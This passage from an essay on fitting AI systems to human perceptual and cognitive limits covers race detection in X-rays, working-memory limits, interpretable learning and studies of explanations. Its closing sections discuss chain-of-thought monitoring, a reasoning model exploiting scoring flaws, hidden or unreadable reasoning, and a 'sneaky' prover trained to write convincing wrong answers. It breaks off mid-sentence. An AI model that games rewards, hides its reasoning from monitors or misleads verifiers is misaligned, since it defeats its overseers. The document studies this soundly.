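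They scored each network by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For Black patients, this is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen Black patient's X-ray a higher score for "Black" than a randomly chosen X-ray from a patient who isn't Black. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The networks scored between 0.97 and 0.99 when the test and training X-rays came from the same collection, and between 0.91 and 0.98 when they came from different collections. The AUC for mammograms was lower, at 0.81.

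The researchers tried several ordinary explanations, and none accounted for much. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' recorded diseases gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and build together reached only 0.65. Black patients have denser bones on average, so the team clipped the brightest pixels to hide the bone. The AUC for Black patients in one collection was still 0.96. However, a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases scored only 0.75, so disease may contribute more than the other tests suggest.

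They then damaged the images to find out where the signal was:

- **Lower resolution.** The AUC stayed above 0.95 at 160 × 160 pixels or more, and was better than chance even at 4 × 4.
- **Cropping.** In most cases one ninth of the image gave almost the same score as the whole.
- **Noise and blur.** Random noise reduced the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring to between 0.64 and 0.72.
- **Removing fine detail.** The networks did well until the images were visibly degraded.
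- **Removing everything except fine detail.** The networks still did well when the radiologists on the team could not tell that the picture was an X-ray.

The study's evidence that clinicians cannot do this is weaker, because it relies on what the paper calls a "widely held, but tacit, belief among radiologists" rather than a measured threshold. Researchers could measure one with the same kind of two-choice test used for the visibility of a spot, showing a pair of X-rays instead of patches. They should also tell the radiologists after each trial whether they were right, since few have ever tried to learn this.

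Some of the signal may be visible to someone who knew where to look. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* reports that networks identified race very accurately from heart MRI scans, but mainly from areas outside the heart, such as the fat under the skin. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that predictions of race from heart ultrasound videos were much weaker, transferred poorly between institutions, and seemed to come from other characteristics that differ between the groups. These results don't overturn the findings on chest X-rays, but they suggest that people sometimes miss a signal only because they have had no reason to look for it.

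A network that can detect race may not use it to diagnose disease, and the evidence on whether networks do so is mixed. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares many diagnostic models and reports that those carrying more information about patients' race, sex or age tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. The correlation was 0.71 for race and the detection of fluid around the lungs. However, *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) describes work by Glocker and others in which diagnostic networks carried about as much racial information as a network trained on everyday photographs, and known gaps in diagnosis tended to disappear after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and the mix of diseases. The correlation is worrying, but it does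 not establish how much of the gap comes from race itself.

### Why a reviewer cannot catch it

A program might require slightly stronger evidence of pneumonia when the patient is Black. A radiologist checking its answers against the same X-rays would notice and correct a missed case if the pneumonia was plain. But the program is most useful on scans where she is unsure, and on those she could not tell its biased answers from its sound ones. She also could not see what the missed cases have in common, since radiologists do not usually have the patient's race in front of them. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy et al., 2021), an earlier version of the X-ray study, warned that a model could misclassify every Black patient without radiologists being able to tell. This slightly overstates the problem, because radiologists would notice some of the individual errors, though not the pattern.

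Looking more closely at the X-rays doesn't help the radiologist. A heat map of the important pixels doesn't help either, because no region of the X-rays consistently accounted for the predictions of race.

A hospital can still find the bias by counting errors separately for each group. Gichoya and colleagues recommend such audits and want medical image collections to include patients' race, since auditors cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. But an audit cannot show whether race affected a particular patient's diagnosis, and the radiologist who signs the report cannot tell either.

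### Filtering the input

The simplest way to impose a human limit is to remove the unwanted signal before the network receives the image. Tests on degraded X-rays suggest that this will be difficult for race, because the signal is present in both coarse structure and fine texture, and in most parts of the image. Banerjee and colleagues could suppress it only by degrading the images so badly that they expected diagnosis to suffer too.

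Milder image editing may reduce how much racial information a diagnostic network absorbs. Sutariya and Petersen trained networks to diagnose chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, then tested how well a small add-on could predict race from the networks' internal activity. To focus the networks on the lungs, they tried cropping each image to a box around the lungs and masking, which blacked out almost everything outside them.

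| Treatment | Race AUC, Boston | Race AUC, Stanford | Diagnosis AUC, Boston | Diagnosis AUC, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |

On the Stanford data, which the networks had not trained on, masking removed the most racial information but also reduced diagnostic performance the most. Cropping barely reduced diagnostic performance but removed much less racial information. In Boston, neither made much difference to the race score. Sutariya and Petersen conclude that cropping can be an effective strategy, which seems generous, because it narrowed the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups only from 0.078 to 0.068 at Stanford, and in Boston the difference grew slightly, from 0.033 to 0.035. They had already taken several precautions against bias, so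 their baseline was low, and the effect might be larger for a carelessly trained network.

In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) randomly rotated, slanted, shrank and bent the training images, expecting this to obscure signs of race, age and sex more than signs of disease. Diagnosis stayed good, and differences in error rate between groups fell by about 22% for sex, 14% for age and 5% for race, the attribute that had prompted the concern.

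A hospital that buys a corrected program cannot assume that the correction will work there. Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on the Boston data, some with methods that remove group information or rebalance the groups. Several methods closed the gaps in Boston with little loss of accuracy. But for 5 of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient attribute they tested, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The models that stayed fair in new places were often those that carried the least demographic information, which is some support for keeping that information out.

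All of these methods target a known problem. They do not give the network a human perceptual threshold, so a signal that nobody has thought of can still reach it.

### Copying the eye and the visual cortex

A more general approach is to put a model of early human vision in front of the network, so that it loses roughly the same visual information that people lose. Firestone describes an experiment in which Elsayed and colleagues passed images through a model of the retina before they reached otherwise standard networks, then looked for perturbations that could still fool several of these networks. A perturbation that made the networks classify a cat as a dog had to add features that looked doglike to people, and people who saw the altered picture very briefly also said "dog".

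VOneNet (Dapello and colleagues, 2020) imitates the primary visual cortex. Its first layer consists of fixed filters that respond to edges of particular sizes and orientations, as cells in that part of the brain do, and it adds random noise like the noise in neurons. A conventional network then processes the output. Adding this layer to ResNet-50, a common network, raised accuracy on photographs altered to fool the network from about 16% to about 51%. Accuracy rose by only about one percentage point on photographs with ordinary damage such as blur, and fell from about 76% to about 72% on clean photographs.

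The noise makes VOneNet the closest of these methods to a real perceptual threshold. People miss faint signals partly because random activity in their nervous systems masks them, and VOneNet's noise has a similar effect. But its designers based the noise level on neurons and tested the result on benchmarks. They did not show that the network and a person stop detecting a given spot at the same contrast. VOneNet still misclassified about half of the attacked photographs.

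Copying biology may not be the best way to get human-like results. *Do machines see like humans?* (Geirhos, 2022) compares people with a wide range of networks on distorted pictures. The amount of training data mattered most. Standard networks with enormous training sets matched or beat people, and to some degree made errors on the same pictures, although none had a particularly brain-like design. Geirhos compares faithful copies of the brain to aeroplanes with feathers. His results are good evidence about how to recognise distorted objects, but they give little evidence on whether a network has stopped using patterns that people miss, because it can give human-like answers while still using them.

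### Training on human judgements

Designers can also leave the input alone and train the network to rely on the parts of it that people rely on. In 2022 Fel and colleagues compared 84 networks with data on which parts of a picture people found important for recognising the object. The more accurate networks tended to match people less. The team's neural harmonizer penalises a network during training when its map of important pixels differs from the human one. This improved both the match and the accuracy, which suggests that designing for human limits does not always reduce performance.

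The harmonizer restricts where a network gets its evidence, but not what kind of evidence it uses. A network could concentrate on a cat's face, as people do, and still rely on a texture in the fur that people cannot see. In X-rays, networks can detect a patient's race from most parts of the image, so making a network look where radiologists look would not remove the racial signal.

Another kind of training uses people's judgements of similarity. *AI's vision problem* (Robbins) describes how researchers show people three pictures and ask which two are most alike, for instance whether a mug is more like a glass or a bowl. Muttenthaler and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) trained a teacher model to imitate these choices, then used it to adjust existing large vision models, so people did not have to judge every picture. The adjusted models agreed better with people, from fine distinctions up to broad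 categories such as animals and vehicles. They also did better on a range of standard tasks, including some with pictures unlike those in training.

Similarity training makes a model's mistakes easier to anticipate. Robbins points out that a system that relies on surface texture might call a hairless cat an elephant. A system with more human-like vision would be unlikely to do that, though it might still confuse the cat with a tiger, which a supervisor would find much easier to understand. But similarity training changes how a model groups the things it detects, and does not stop it from detecting signals too faint for people to perceive.

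### Whether matching people means perceiving like them

These methods are usually judged by a score for how well their results agree with people. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, argue that such scores show much less than researchers claim. They borrow the example of a digital clock, which predicts the time on a mechanical clock perfectly although the two work in entirely different ways. Brain-Score, a popular benchmark, rates networks by how well they predict behaviour and brain activity, but it averages over many kinds of picture. One study that supplied its data compared photographs with line drawings to find out how much people and networks depend on shape, and the averaging discards that comparison.

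Bowers and colleagues recommend controlled experiments in which the researcher changes one property of an image and observes the effect. This method suits a requirement that a network ignore signals people cannot perceive. Agreement with people on ordinary pictures cannot show that the network meets this requirement, because the signals people miss and the ones they see usually point to the same answer. A tester would have to change only what people cannot detect and check that the output stays the same.

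Firestone worries about the opposite mistake of concluding from a machine's odd errors that it perceives nothing like a person. He distinguishes what a system knows (competence) from what it shows under particular conditions (performance). Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't know that things fall. He asks researchers to make comparisons fair by giving machines human limits, as Elsayed's retina does, by giving people machine limits, or by giving each a suitable version of the task.

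Zhou and Firestone used patterns that look like noise but that networks confidently label as, say, a crossword puzzle. People would normally describe such a picture as bars on a swirling background. When they had to choose from the network's own labels, they chose the same one as the network more often than chance would predict. Some differences remain even in a fair test. In one study, nine networks could learn to tell whether two shapes were touching, but did little better than chance at telling whether the shapes were the same, which people find trivial.

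Firestone treats visual acuity as a superficial limit, with good reason when the goal is to study the mind. But to a supervisor, it doesn't matter whether her eyes or her understanding keep her from seeing what the program responded to.

The boundary between signals people can and cannot perceive is also not sharp. In 2023 Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two copies of a photograph, each altered to push a neural network towards a different answer, and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. People picked the copy altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 255, as the psychometric function predicts for signals below the threshold. A ban on every signal people cannot perceive would therefore have no clear meaning, but a rule could ban reliance on signals that people detect less than, for example,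 75% of the time in a two-choice test.

### Signals worth keeping

A rule against using signals that people cannot perceive would sometimes do harm. Gichoya and colleagues mention programs that use photographs of the retina to estimate whether a patient smokes or has high blood pressure. If a signal too faint for any doctor to see could help predict a heart attack, few patients would want the hospital to filter it out.

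Limiting medical AI to signals that clinicians usually notice might not make medicine fairer. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than their X-rays seem to justify. Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a network on knee X-rays to predict the pain patients reported instead of the grades radiologists give. The standard grades explained 9% of the racial difference in pain, and the network's predictions explained 43%. The network had detected features of the knee that the grading system leaves out, and a network limited to what radiologists usually notice would have missed them too.

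An X-ray machine turns radiation, which people cannot perceive, into a picture in light and dark, which radiologists can check because they have learned what the shapes mean. Designers could similarly exaggerate some of the patterns that networks use until doctors can see them and argue about them. They would first have to isolate each pattern, and Gichoya and colleagues tried and failed to isolate the one that networks use to identify a patient's race in chest X-rays.

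## How complex an explanation people can follow

Even if doctors could see every pattern that a network responds to, they might not be able to follow how the network combines them. A person following an explanation has to keep its parts in working memory while combining them, and working memory is small. To keep explanations small enough to follow, a designer needs to know how much working memory can hold and what to count when measuring an explanation's size.

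### Seven items or four

The usual answer is seven, from George Miller's 1956 paper *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. The paper describes two limits near that number. People can reliably identify only about seven pitches when they hear tones one at a time, and they can repeat back only about seven items from a list they hear. Miller thought these limits had different causes, as lecture notes by Ward (1997) explain. The amount of information limits how well people judge tones, but immediate memory holds a fairly constant number of items, which Miller called chunks, however much information each one contains. For example, people can repeat about six words whether the words are long or short.

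In 1975 Alan Baddeley and two colleagues found that people can remember about as many words as they can say aloud in two seconds, so they remember fewer long words than short ones. In *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001), Nelson Cowan argued that seven items is too high an estimate of short-term memory capacity because people silently rehearse a list and group its items as they hear it. When experimenters prevented both, for example by flashing a display too briefly to rehearse, most adults held three to five chunks.

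Both figures limit how much of a written explanation a reader can combine at one time, but not how long it can be, because the reader can look back at the page. Graeme Halford and colleagues (2005) tested this limit more directly in *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* They gave graphs of how several factors interact to academics who were used to statistics. One problem described how far people's preference for fresh cake over frozen depended on factors such as flavour and icing. The academics became slower and less accurate as the number of factors went from three to four, and with five they did no better than chance, although the graphs stayed in front of them. This result is probably more useful to a designer than Miller's or Cowan's, because following a model usually means seeing how its inputs interact.

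### Why a chunk depends on the reader

A chunk has no fixed size. Miller described how Sidney Smith taught himself to repeat about 40 binary digits by turning each group of five into a single number. He was still remembering about eight things, but each stood for five digits.

William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a board and then tested their memory of it. According to the ChessProgramming.org page *William Chase*, lower-rated players remembered less of positions from real games, but players at all levels did about equally well when the pieces were placed at random. The usual interpretation is that strong players, without trying to, see a castled king and its pawns as one familiar group, and random boards have few such groups. Later research found that masters keep a small advantage even on random boards. Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*,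 cites an estimate that a grandmaster knows about 50,000 patterns.

Chase and Anders Ericsson later trained a student to remember digits for more than 230 hours, and his span rose from 7 digits to 79. He was a keen runner, so he remembered groups of three or four digits as race times. When the researchers switched to letters, his span fell back to about six. Practice had given him bigger chunks for one kind of material without enlarging his working memory. The grandmasters who learned AlphaZero's chess concepts may have improved in the same way.

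A doctor can hold "septic shock" in mind as one idea, but the patient's family may need to remember an infection, a fall in blood pressure and failing organs. A rule that an explanation may contain at most four items is therefore meaningless unless it specifies the reader. Rudin's limit of 7±2 "cognitive entities" has this defect, and so did an earlier limit. According to *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020), an early chess-learning program allowed 7±2 clauses in each definition, based on Miller's number. Nobody had shown that people remember a clause as a single chunk.

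### Michie's measurements and Shapiro's repair

Donald Michie tried to locate the human window by measuring programs instead of people. In 1982 he compared three programs that answered the same question about one chess ending. One searched through the possible moves, and another looked the position up in a table, as Thompson's program did. The third used a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next. A learning program had worked out the tree from examples.

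| Method | Time (milliseconds) | Memory (thousands of words) |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 7.67 | 2.1 |
| Lookup table | 1.12 | 67.7 |
| Learned decision tree | 0.96 | 2.5 |

The tree took an eighth of the search's time and about a twenty-seventh of the table's memory. Because it needed little calculation and storage, it seemed to lie in the window. But Ai and colleagues report that chess experts had difficulty understanding the decision trees from this line of research because the trees were too complex. Time and memory measure the computer's effort, and a tree that a computer runs through in a millisecond may still have more branches than a person can follow.

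Alen Shapiro, a doctoral student at Edinburgh, tried to make decision trees readable. He wanted their rules to be "brain-compatible", meaning that a person could understand them and check them mentally against any case. He illustrated the idea of a decision tree with one about umbrellas. If the weather is dry or blustery, the umbrella stays closed. If it is wet, the next question is whether you are sheltered and, if not, whether you are already soaked. Anyone can check that tree, but a tree for a whole chess ending is much harder to check because it mixes questions about several different threats.

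Shapiro applied a method called structured induction to the chess ending of king and pawn against king and rook, with the pawn one square from promotion. The ending has 209,718 legal positions, and the chess masters he consulted believed nobody could write rules for it. A chess expert first broke the ending into smaller problems, such as whether Black has a double attack. A learning program then built a small decision tree for each problem from examples the expert supplied. This suited the experts, who could rarely say how they judged a position but could easily produce examples. The result was nine small trees on four levels that together classified the positions correctly.

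In Miller's terms, the name of each smaller problem is a chunk. A reader can treat "double attack" as a single idea at the top level and look at its details only when necessary, but a person has to design the hierarchy by hand. Shapiro also asked whether his rules could serve as a training aid once translated into English. That depends on how readers respond to them, so it can't be determined by checking the rules against a database of positions.

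### Three grades of learning

In 1988 Michie described three grades of machine learning. A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner must also state what it has learned in symbols, such as written rules. An ultra-strong learner must also teach people, so that they perform better after studying its rules than after studying the examples alone. The third grade is needed because a program can write out its rules in full, and so count as a strong learner, even if nobody can use them, as the experts' trouble with decision trees shows.

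Few researchers took up Michie's idea. According to *Ultra-strong machine learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018), later definitions of machine learning kept only accuracy because it was easy to measure and comprehensibility was not, which ultimately favoured statistical methods. The study returned to Michie's idea and tested it on people.

In the first set of experiments, people's understanding of a program depended on both its complexity and whether it used anonymous names. A learning program that has to define "grandparent" may create a parent relation and label it "p1". The logic is the same as if it were called "parent", but the reader has to work out what p1 means. Two explanations of equal length can therefore differ a good deal in difficulty, and a limit on length alone doesn't account for this.

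In Muggleton and colleagues' second experiment, participants could not learn a relational concept from examples, but they correctly applied a definition of it produced by a program called Metagol. This met Michie's test for ultra-strong learning. But applying a definition is a modest kind of understanding, closer to following an instruction than to knowing when the instruction is wrong.

### The cognitive window

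Ai and colleagues next asked whether a machine's explanation could do harm. They defined an explanation's effect as the average score of people who studied it minus the average score of people who had only the examples, so a negative effect means the explanation made people worse at the task. They also proposed a cognitive window, a formal version of Michie's human window, with one bound on how complex a theory is and another on the effort of applying it.

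The first bound treats learning as a search through possible theories. A theory here is a list of clauses, each with a conclusion and one or more conditions. To write a clause, a learner picks one of $m$ templates and fills the conclusion and up to $j$ conditions with any of $p$ predicates, which are properties or relations such as "this move leads from one board to another". That allows $m \times p^{1+j}$ different clauses. If the people in a group can all understand at most $n$ clauses, the bound is the number of theories of that length:

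$$B = m^n p^{(1+j)n}$$

The game in the study had four templates, two predicates and at most two conditions, so each clause could take $4 \times 2^3 = 32$ forms.

| Clauses ($n$) | Possible theories ($32^n$) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 1,048,576 |
| 7 | 34,359,738,368 |

Ai and colleagues conjecture that an explanation does harm when its theory comes from a larger space than the group's bound.

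The large numbers are less informative than they look, because once the templates and predicates are fixed, the bound depends only on the number of clauses. "At most a million theories" then means the same as "at most four clauses". The count of two predicates also omits the names the learning program invents for intermediate steps. More fundamentally, someone who reads a rule does not have to search for it. The 2018 experiment had just shown that people can apply a definition they could not find for themselves, and the number of rival definitions does not explain this difference. The bound may still work as a rough measure of how much a person has to take in. But it requires every member of the group to understand the theory, so one struggling reader could lower it for everybody. A specification would normally set the percentage of the population that must understand.

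The second bound concerns the effort of using a theory once a person has learned it. Ai and colleagues estimate this effort by counting the symbols the person has to process. A noughts-and-crosses board counts as 10 symbols, one for the board itself and one for each of its nine squares. Asking for a move from that board counts as 12, because the question adds the word "move" and an unknown. The answer counts as 21, because it contains two boards, and noting that the search has succeeded adds 1. The total for one move is therefore 34. They expect the machine's theory to bring no benefit if its total is at least as high as the total for solving the problem directly, using only the basic rules of the game.

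A theory can take less mental effort to apply if it contains a shortcut. One useful shortcut in noughts and crosses is to count pairs, where a pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. A player looking for a win in two moves would otherwise have to consider every reply by the opponent. With the shortcut, the player only has to look for a move that creates two pairs and leaves the opponent with none, since the opponent can block only one pair. The shortcut doesn't reduce the effort of finding an immediate win, because the player just completes the line.

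The two bounds together imply three predictions. Explaining immediate wins should not help, because the theory saves no effort. Explaining two-move wins should help, because the theory has two clauses and saves effort. Explaining three-move wins should do harm, because the theory, though it also saves effort, has seven clauses once it includes the two-move rule it relies on.

### The Island Game

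Most adults already know noughts and crosses, so Ai and colleagues disguised it as the Island Game. Two players take turns to occupy nine territories spread over three islands, and each territory has one or more resources. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Few people would notice that the islands correspond to the rows of the ordinary game, and the resources to its columns and diagonals.

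The researchers recruited 90 adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The main analysis covers 58 of them, 29 in each group. Everyone first chose the best move in 15 positions, five for each length of win. They then practised on further positions and learned which of two moves was right. One group also received explanations in words and coloured boards, which the researchers had adapted from the machine's rules. Everyone finished with the first 15 positions again, rotated or flipped.

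The results broadly matched the predictions. For immediate wins, the explanations made no clear difference. For two-move wins, the group given explanations did better than the group without them (p = 0.028, a 2.8% probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect). For three-move wins, the two groups started level, but the explained group's scores fell after the explanations (p = 0.005). Because there were three lengths of win, a strict reader might divide the usual 5% threshold by three. Only the harm on three-move wins would meet that stricter standard.

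The evidence for the window is weaker than this pattern suggests. Ai and colleagues had already run three trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, on London undergraduates, German schoolchildren and Mechanical Turk workers, and found no consistent effect. They think the adults knew the game too well and the explanations overwhelmed the children. That may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and an effect is more likely to appear by chance in at least one of four trials than in a single trial. They also analysed only people whose first scores were close to the average, to exclude those who had nothing to learn or could not work the interface. This aim is sensible, but it limits the result to average beginners. A parallel trial with students at the University of Bamberg ended up with two people in one group and seven in the other, too few to show anything.

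The bound came from the same experiment. Some participants wrote down the strategy behind their moves, and the researchers counted how many parts of the machine's rule they mentioned. From these counts they set the bound at two clauses for the Mechanical Turk workers and four for the students, and noted that the seven-clause theory exceeded both. But they had no theory with three to six clauses, so any bound from two to six would have fitted the scores equally well. What people write also depends on their patience, and Mechanical Turk workers have little reason to write more than they must. A proper test would estimate the bound from one group of people and use it to predict the scores of another.

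The explanations seem to have improved people's moves without enabling many of them to say why the moves were right, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants supervisors to give reasons. Mechanical Turk workers who had seen explanations wrote 37 answers about two-move wins, and only 2 described the strategy well. Among workers who had not seen explanations, 1 of 33 answers did. Nobody described the strategy for a three-move win well.

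### Teaching in stages

If seven clauses are too many at once, a teacher might present them in smaller groups. A follow-up study, *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022), taught merge sort, a standard sorting method, to people with no programming background. Participants used a balance to compare the weights of pieces of fruit, two at a time. Some learned to merge two ordered rows before learning to sort a jumbled one, while others learned to sort first.

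People who learned merging first did better, and some worked out for themselves that they could sort small groups and then merge them. When they also saw explanations based on the machine's rules, they adapted their strategies and improved further. Ai and colleagues argue that the first lesson reduces the search needed in the second. The formula from the earlier paper gives a rough estimate of the reduction. A learner taught a four-clause theory in one piece has to search about a million possibilities. If the theory is split into two lessons of two clauses each, the learner searches 1,024 theories in the first lesson and 11,664 in the second. The second search is larger because the learner now has a third predicate to use.

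This suggests that the window is probably a limit on each lesson rather than on the whole theory. Shapiro's nine small trees would be consistent with that. But teaching in stages takes time, which the operators at Three Mile Island did not have while the alarms were sounding. A designer can rely on staged teaching only for knowledge that supervisors can acquire before they start work.

### Which kind of complexity matters

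In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), Isaac Lage and colleagues tried to separate the things that make an explanation complex. They wrote sets of rules about what imaginary aliens like to eat and which medicines the aliens need, so that readers could not rely on what they already knew. Readers had to work out what the rules recommended, check a recommendation, or decide whether it would change if one fact changed.

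The researchers varied the length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts, and how often the same condition appeared. New concepts slowed people down most, followed by length, and repetition made little difference. The pattern was similar for both subject areas and all three tasks. It appeared mainly in response times, because people could usually get the answer if they kept at it. The limit on complexity might therefore be looser for a radiologist with ten minutes to spare than for an air traffic controller.

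Lage's result seems to contradict Shapiro, who made his rules readable by adding named concepts. The results probably differ because of familiarity. Lage's readers met each concept for the first time and had to look up its definition, whereas Shapiro's concepts came from chess experts who had known them for years. Players of the Island Game also learned what a pair was before they needed it. A new concept takes up working memory until the reader knows it well, and after that it frees some up. Designers who shorten an explanation by using many new terms may make it harder for other people to follow.

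### Following a model and catching its mistakes

All these experiments test whether people can follow a rule. Michie wanted people to follow a machine's reasoning so that they could reject its wrong decisions, but spotting those decisions turns out to be a different ability. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) tested both abilities in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. They published their analysis plans in advance, which makes their results easier to trust than those from the Island Game.

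Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw how it weighed each fact, while others saw only its prediction. The models were otherwise equivalent, so any difference in how participants behaved came from the display.

People who could see inside the two-fact model were the best at predicting its output, as Rudin would expect. But they did not follow that output more closely when doing so would have helped them. And when the model made a large mistake, as with an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see its workings were worse at noticing and correcting it than people who could not. The researchers think they had too much information to deal with. Someone checking the model's arithmetic may have little attention left for the odd apartment.

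This is the most awkward finding for the argument from interpretability. Rudin hoped that a judge who could see a model's few inputs would notice what they left out, and this experiment suggests that seeing the inputs may not be enough. It is not decisive, because the participants were not property experts and had little to lose by being wrong. A judge who knows the case is more likely to notice an omission than these participants were. The model was also visible throughout the experiment. A designer could instead ask supervisors to look at the case first, flag anything unusual about it, and only then open the model. However the model is displayed, a test of whether a system is readable should include cases where the system is wrong, since a supervisor can predict its output perfectly and still miss every error.

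### Explanations from language models

A language model can explain the same decision in one sentence or ten pages and define any term the reader does not know, so in principle it suits human limits well. The doctor could read "septic shock" and the family could read a longer version, without anyone having to write both. But readers also have to judge how far to believe an explanation, and its length affects that judgment.

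Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to judge from a model's explanations how likely its answers were to be right. People generally overestimated how reliable the answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though answers with longer explanations were no more accurate. People's judgements improved when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's own uncertainty.

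*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, a 2025 study led by Sunnie Kim, found that explanations made people more likely to accept a model's answers, right or wrong. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. An explanation that reads smoothly, with no visible contradictions, can therefore remove one of the few clues that an answer is wrong.

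The models in these studies are now old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on the same kind of question. The problem remains because people who rarely see errors may check for them less. Limiting the length of explanations would stop a model from gaining credibility by writing more, but it would not ensure that readers understood. Neither study gives a number of words or ideas at which understanding begins to fail.

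### Explanations in both directions

So far, explanations have gone only from the machine to the person. A teacher normally finds out what a pupil is thinking before correcting the pupil. Ai and colleagues give a small example from the Island Game. One participant could have won at once by completing an island but made a different move. From that single move, Metagol derived a rule that would account for it, which was to stop the opponent from taking another island. A machine could have used this rule to tell the player, "You were right to see the threat, but you could already have won." The general explanation of winning moves did not mention this player's mistake.

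A. Baskar, Ashwin Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) developed the idea further in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*. In their scheme, a person and a machine send each other predictions with reasons. The recipient of a message can ratify, refute or reject it, or revise their own view in response. The exchange is intelligible to the person if the machine's messages lead the person to ratify or revise something. It is intelligible both ways if the person's messages also lead the machine to ratify or revise something. A doctor who tells a program that a shadow on an X-ray is only a fold of skin should be able to change its prediction, or at least get a reason why not.

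This is closer to what Michie and Johnston asked for than a one-way explanation is, since the officer with the missile report has to be able to argue back. Explanations can also be short, because the machine can add detail only where the person objects. However, the scheme records agreement, and a tired doctor may ratify an explanation without following it. The record will look the same as if she had followed it. To find out whether she understood, someone would still have to give her new cases, including some that the machine gets wrong.

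## Requiring models to reason in language people can read

Many language models produce text for their own use as well as explanations for readers. Given a hard question, such a model writes out intermediate steps, sometimes for pages, before it answers. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought. If they are in ordinary English, a supervisor can read how the model arrived at its answer without asking for an explanation afterwards. A developer who requires English therefore restricts how the system computes as well as what it reports, which is what Michie and Johnston wanted.

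### Why a model needs to write things down

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, networks that write one token at a time. To choose a token, a transformer passes numbers up through a fixed stack of layers, each of which carries out one stage of calculation. Only the token itself goes from the top of the stack back to the bottom, and the network reads it along with the earlier text when it chooses the next one. A calculation with more successive stages than the stack has layers must therefore go through the written text at some point. Similarly, few people can multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads, because working memory is too small, but most can do it on paper.

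*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) has 41 authors, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. It argues that the most dangerous things an AI system might do, such as sabotaging a project unnoticed, probably take a lot of planning. If the model cannot do that planning inside its layers, it has to write it down, where a monitor can read it. The monitor is usually another AI program, since no person could keep up with the volume of text. A model may also write out its reasoning from habit on tasks it could manage without doing so, but this gives weaker protection because further training can change the habit.

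The argument shows that some of the reasoning must be in the text, but not that people can understand it. A model could in principle give English words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing before they learn to reason. The researchers also leave open whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning.

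Reading the text does seem to help. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues looked for cases where OpenAI's o3-mini cheated on programming tasks by exploiting flaws in the scoring (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*). A monitor that read the model's reasoning could be far more effective than one that saw only its actions and outputs, even when the monitor was a weaker model.

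### Reasoning in internal vectors

Just before a transformer picks a token, its state is a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. Writing the token discards most of this information. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6), while a vector of 4,000 16-bit numbers can hold 64,000 bits. A network probably uses only a small part of that capacity, but the difference is large enough to tempt engineers to let a model reason by feeding vectors back into itself instead of writing tokens.

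A looped transformer can reason without leaving anything a person could read. It sends its numbers through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything, and each pass is a step of reasoning. Kahn (2026) describes the design for general readers in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* and mentions studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

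In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak recalls that ten years earlier researchers expected all capable AI agents to reason in ways people could not read. Supervisors could then have monitored only the agents' behaviour. He considers readable reasoning lucky, because it came from the way engineers happened to build transformers, and they could build something else.

### Helpful and sneaky models

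In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early direct test of training a model to be legible, using school maths problems. They first rewarded a model only for correct final answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each question in several different ways, and became largely unintelligible later in training.

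The researchers gave solutions to human contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each was right. The contractors reliably judged solutions from before the training, but they were slower and made more mistakes with later ones. The decline was worst on problems that the model often got wrong, where a human check would be most useful.

The researchers then tried a different method with two models. A large prover writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier scores how convincing they are. The prover has two roles. In the helpful role it should write a correct solution that convinces the verifier, and in the sneaky role it should write a wrong one that does. For each problem, the researchers took a batch of solutions and subtracted the average score from each solution's score to get $V'$. The prover's reward was

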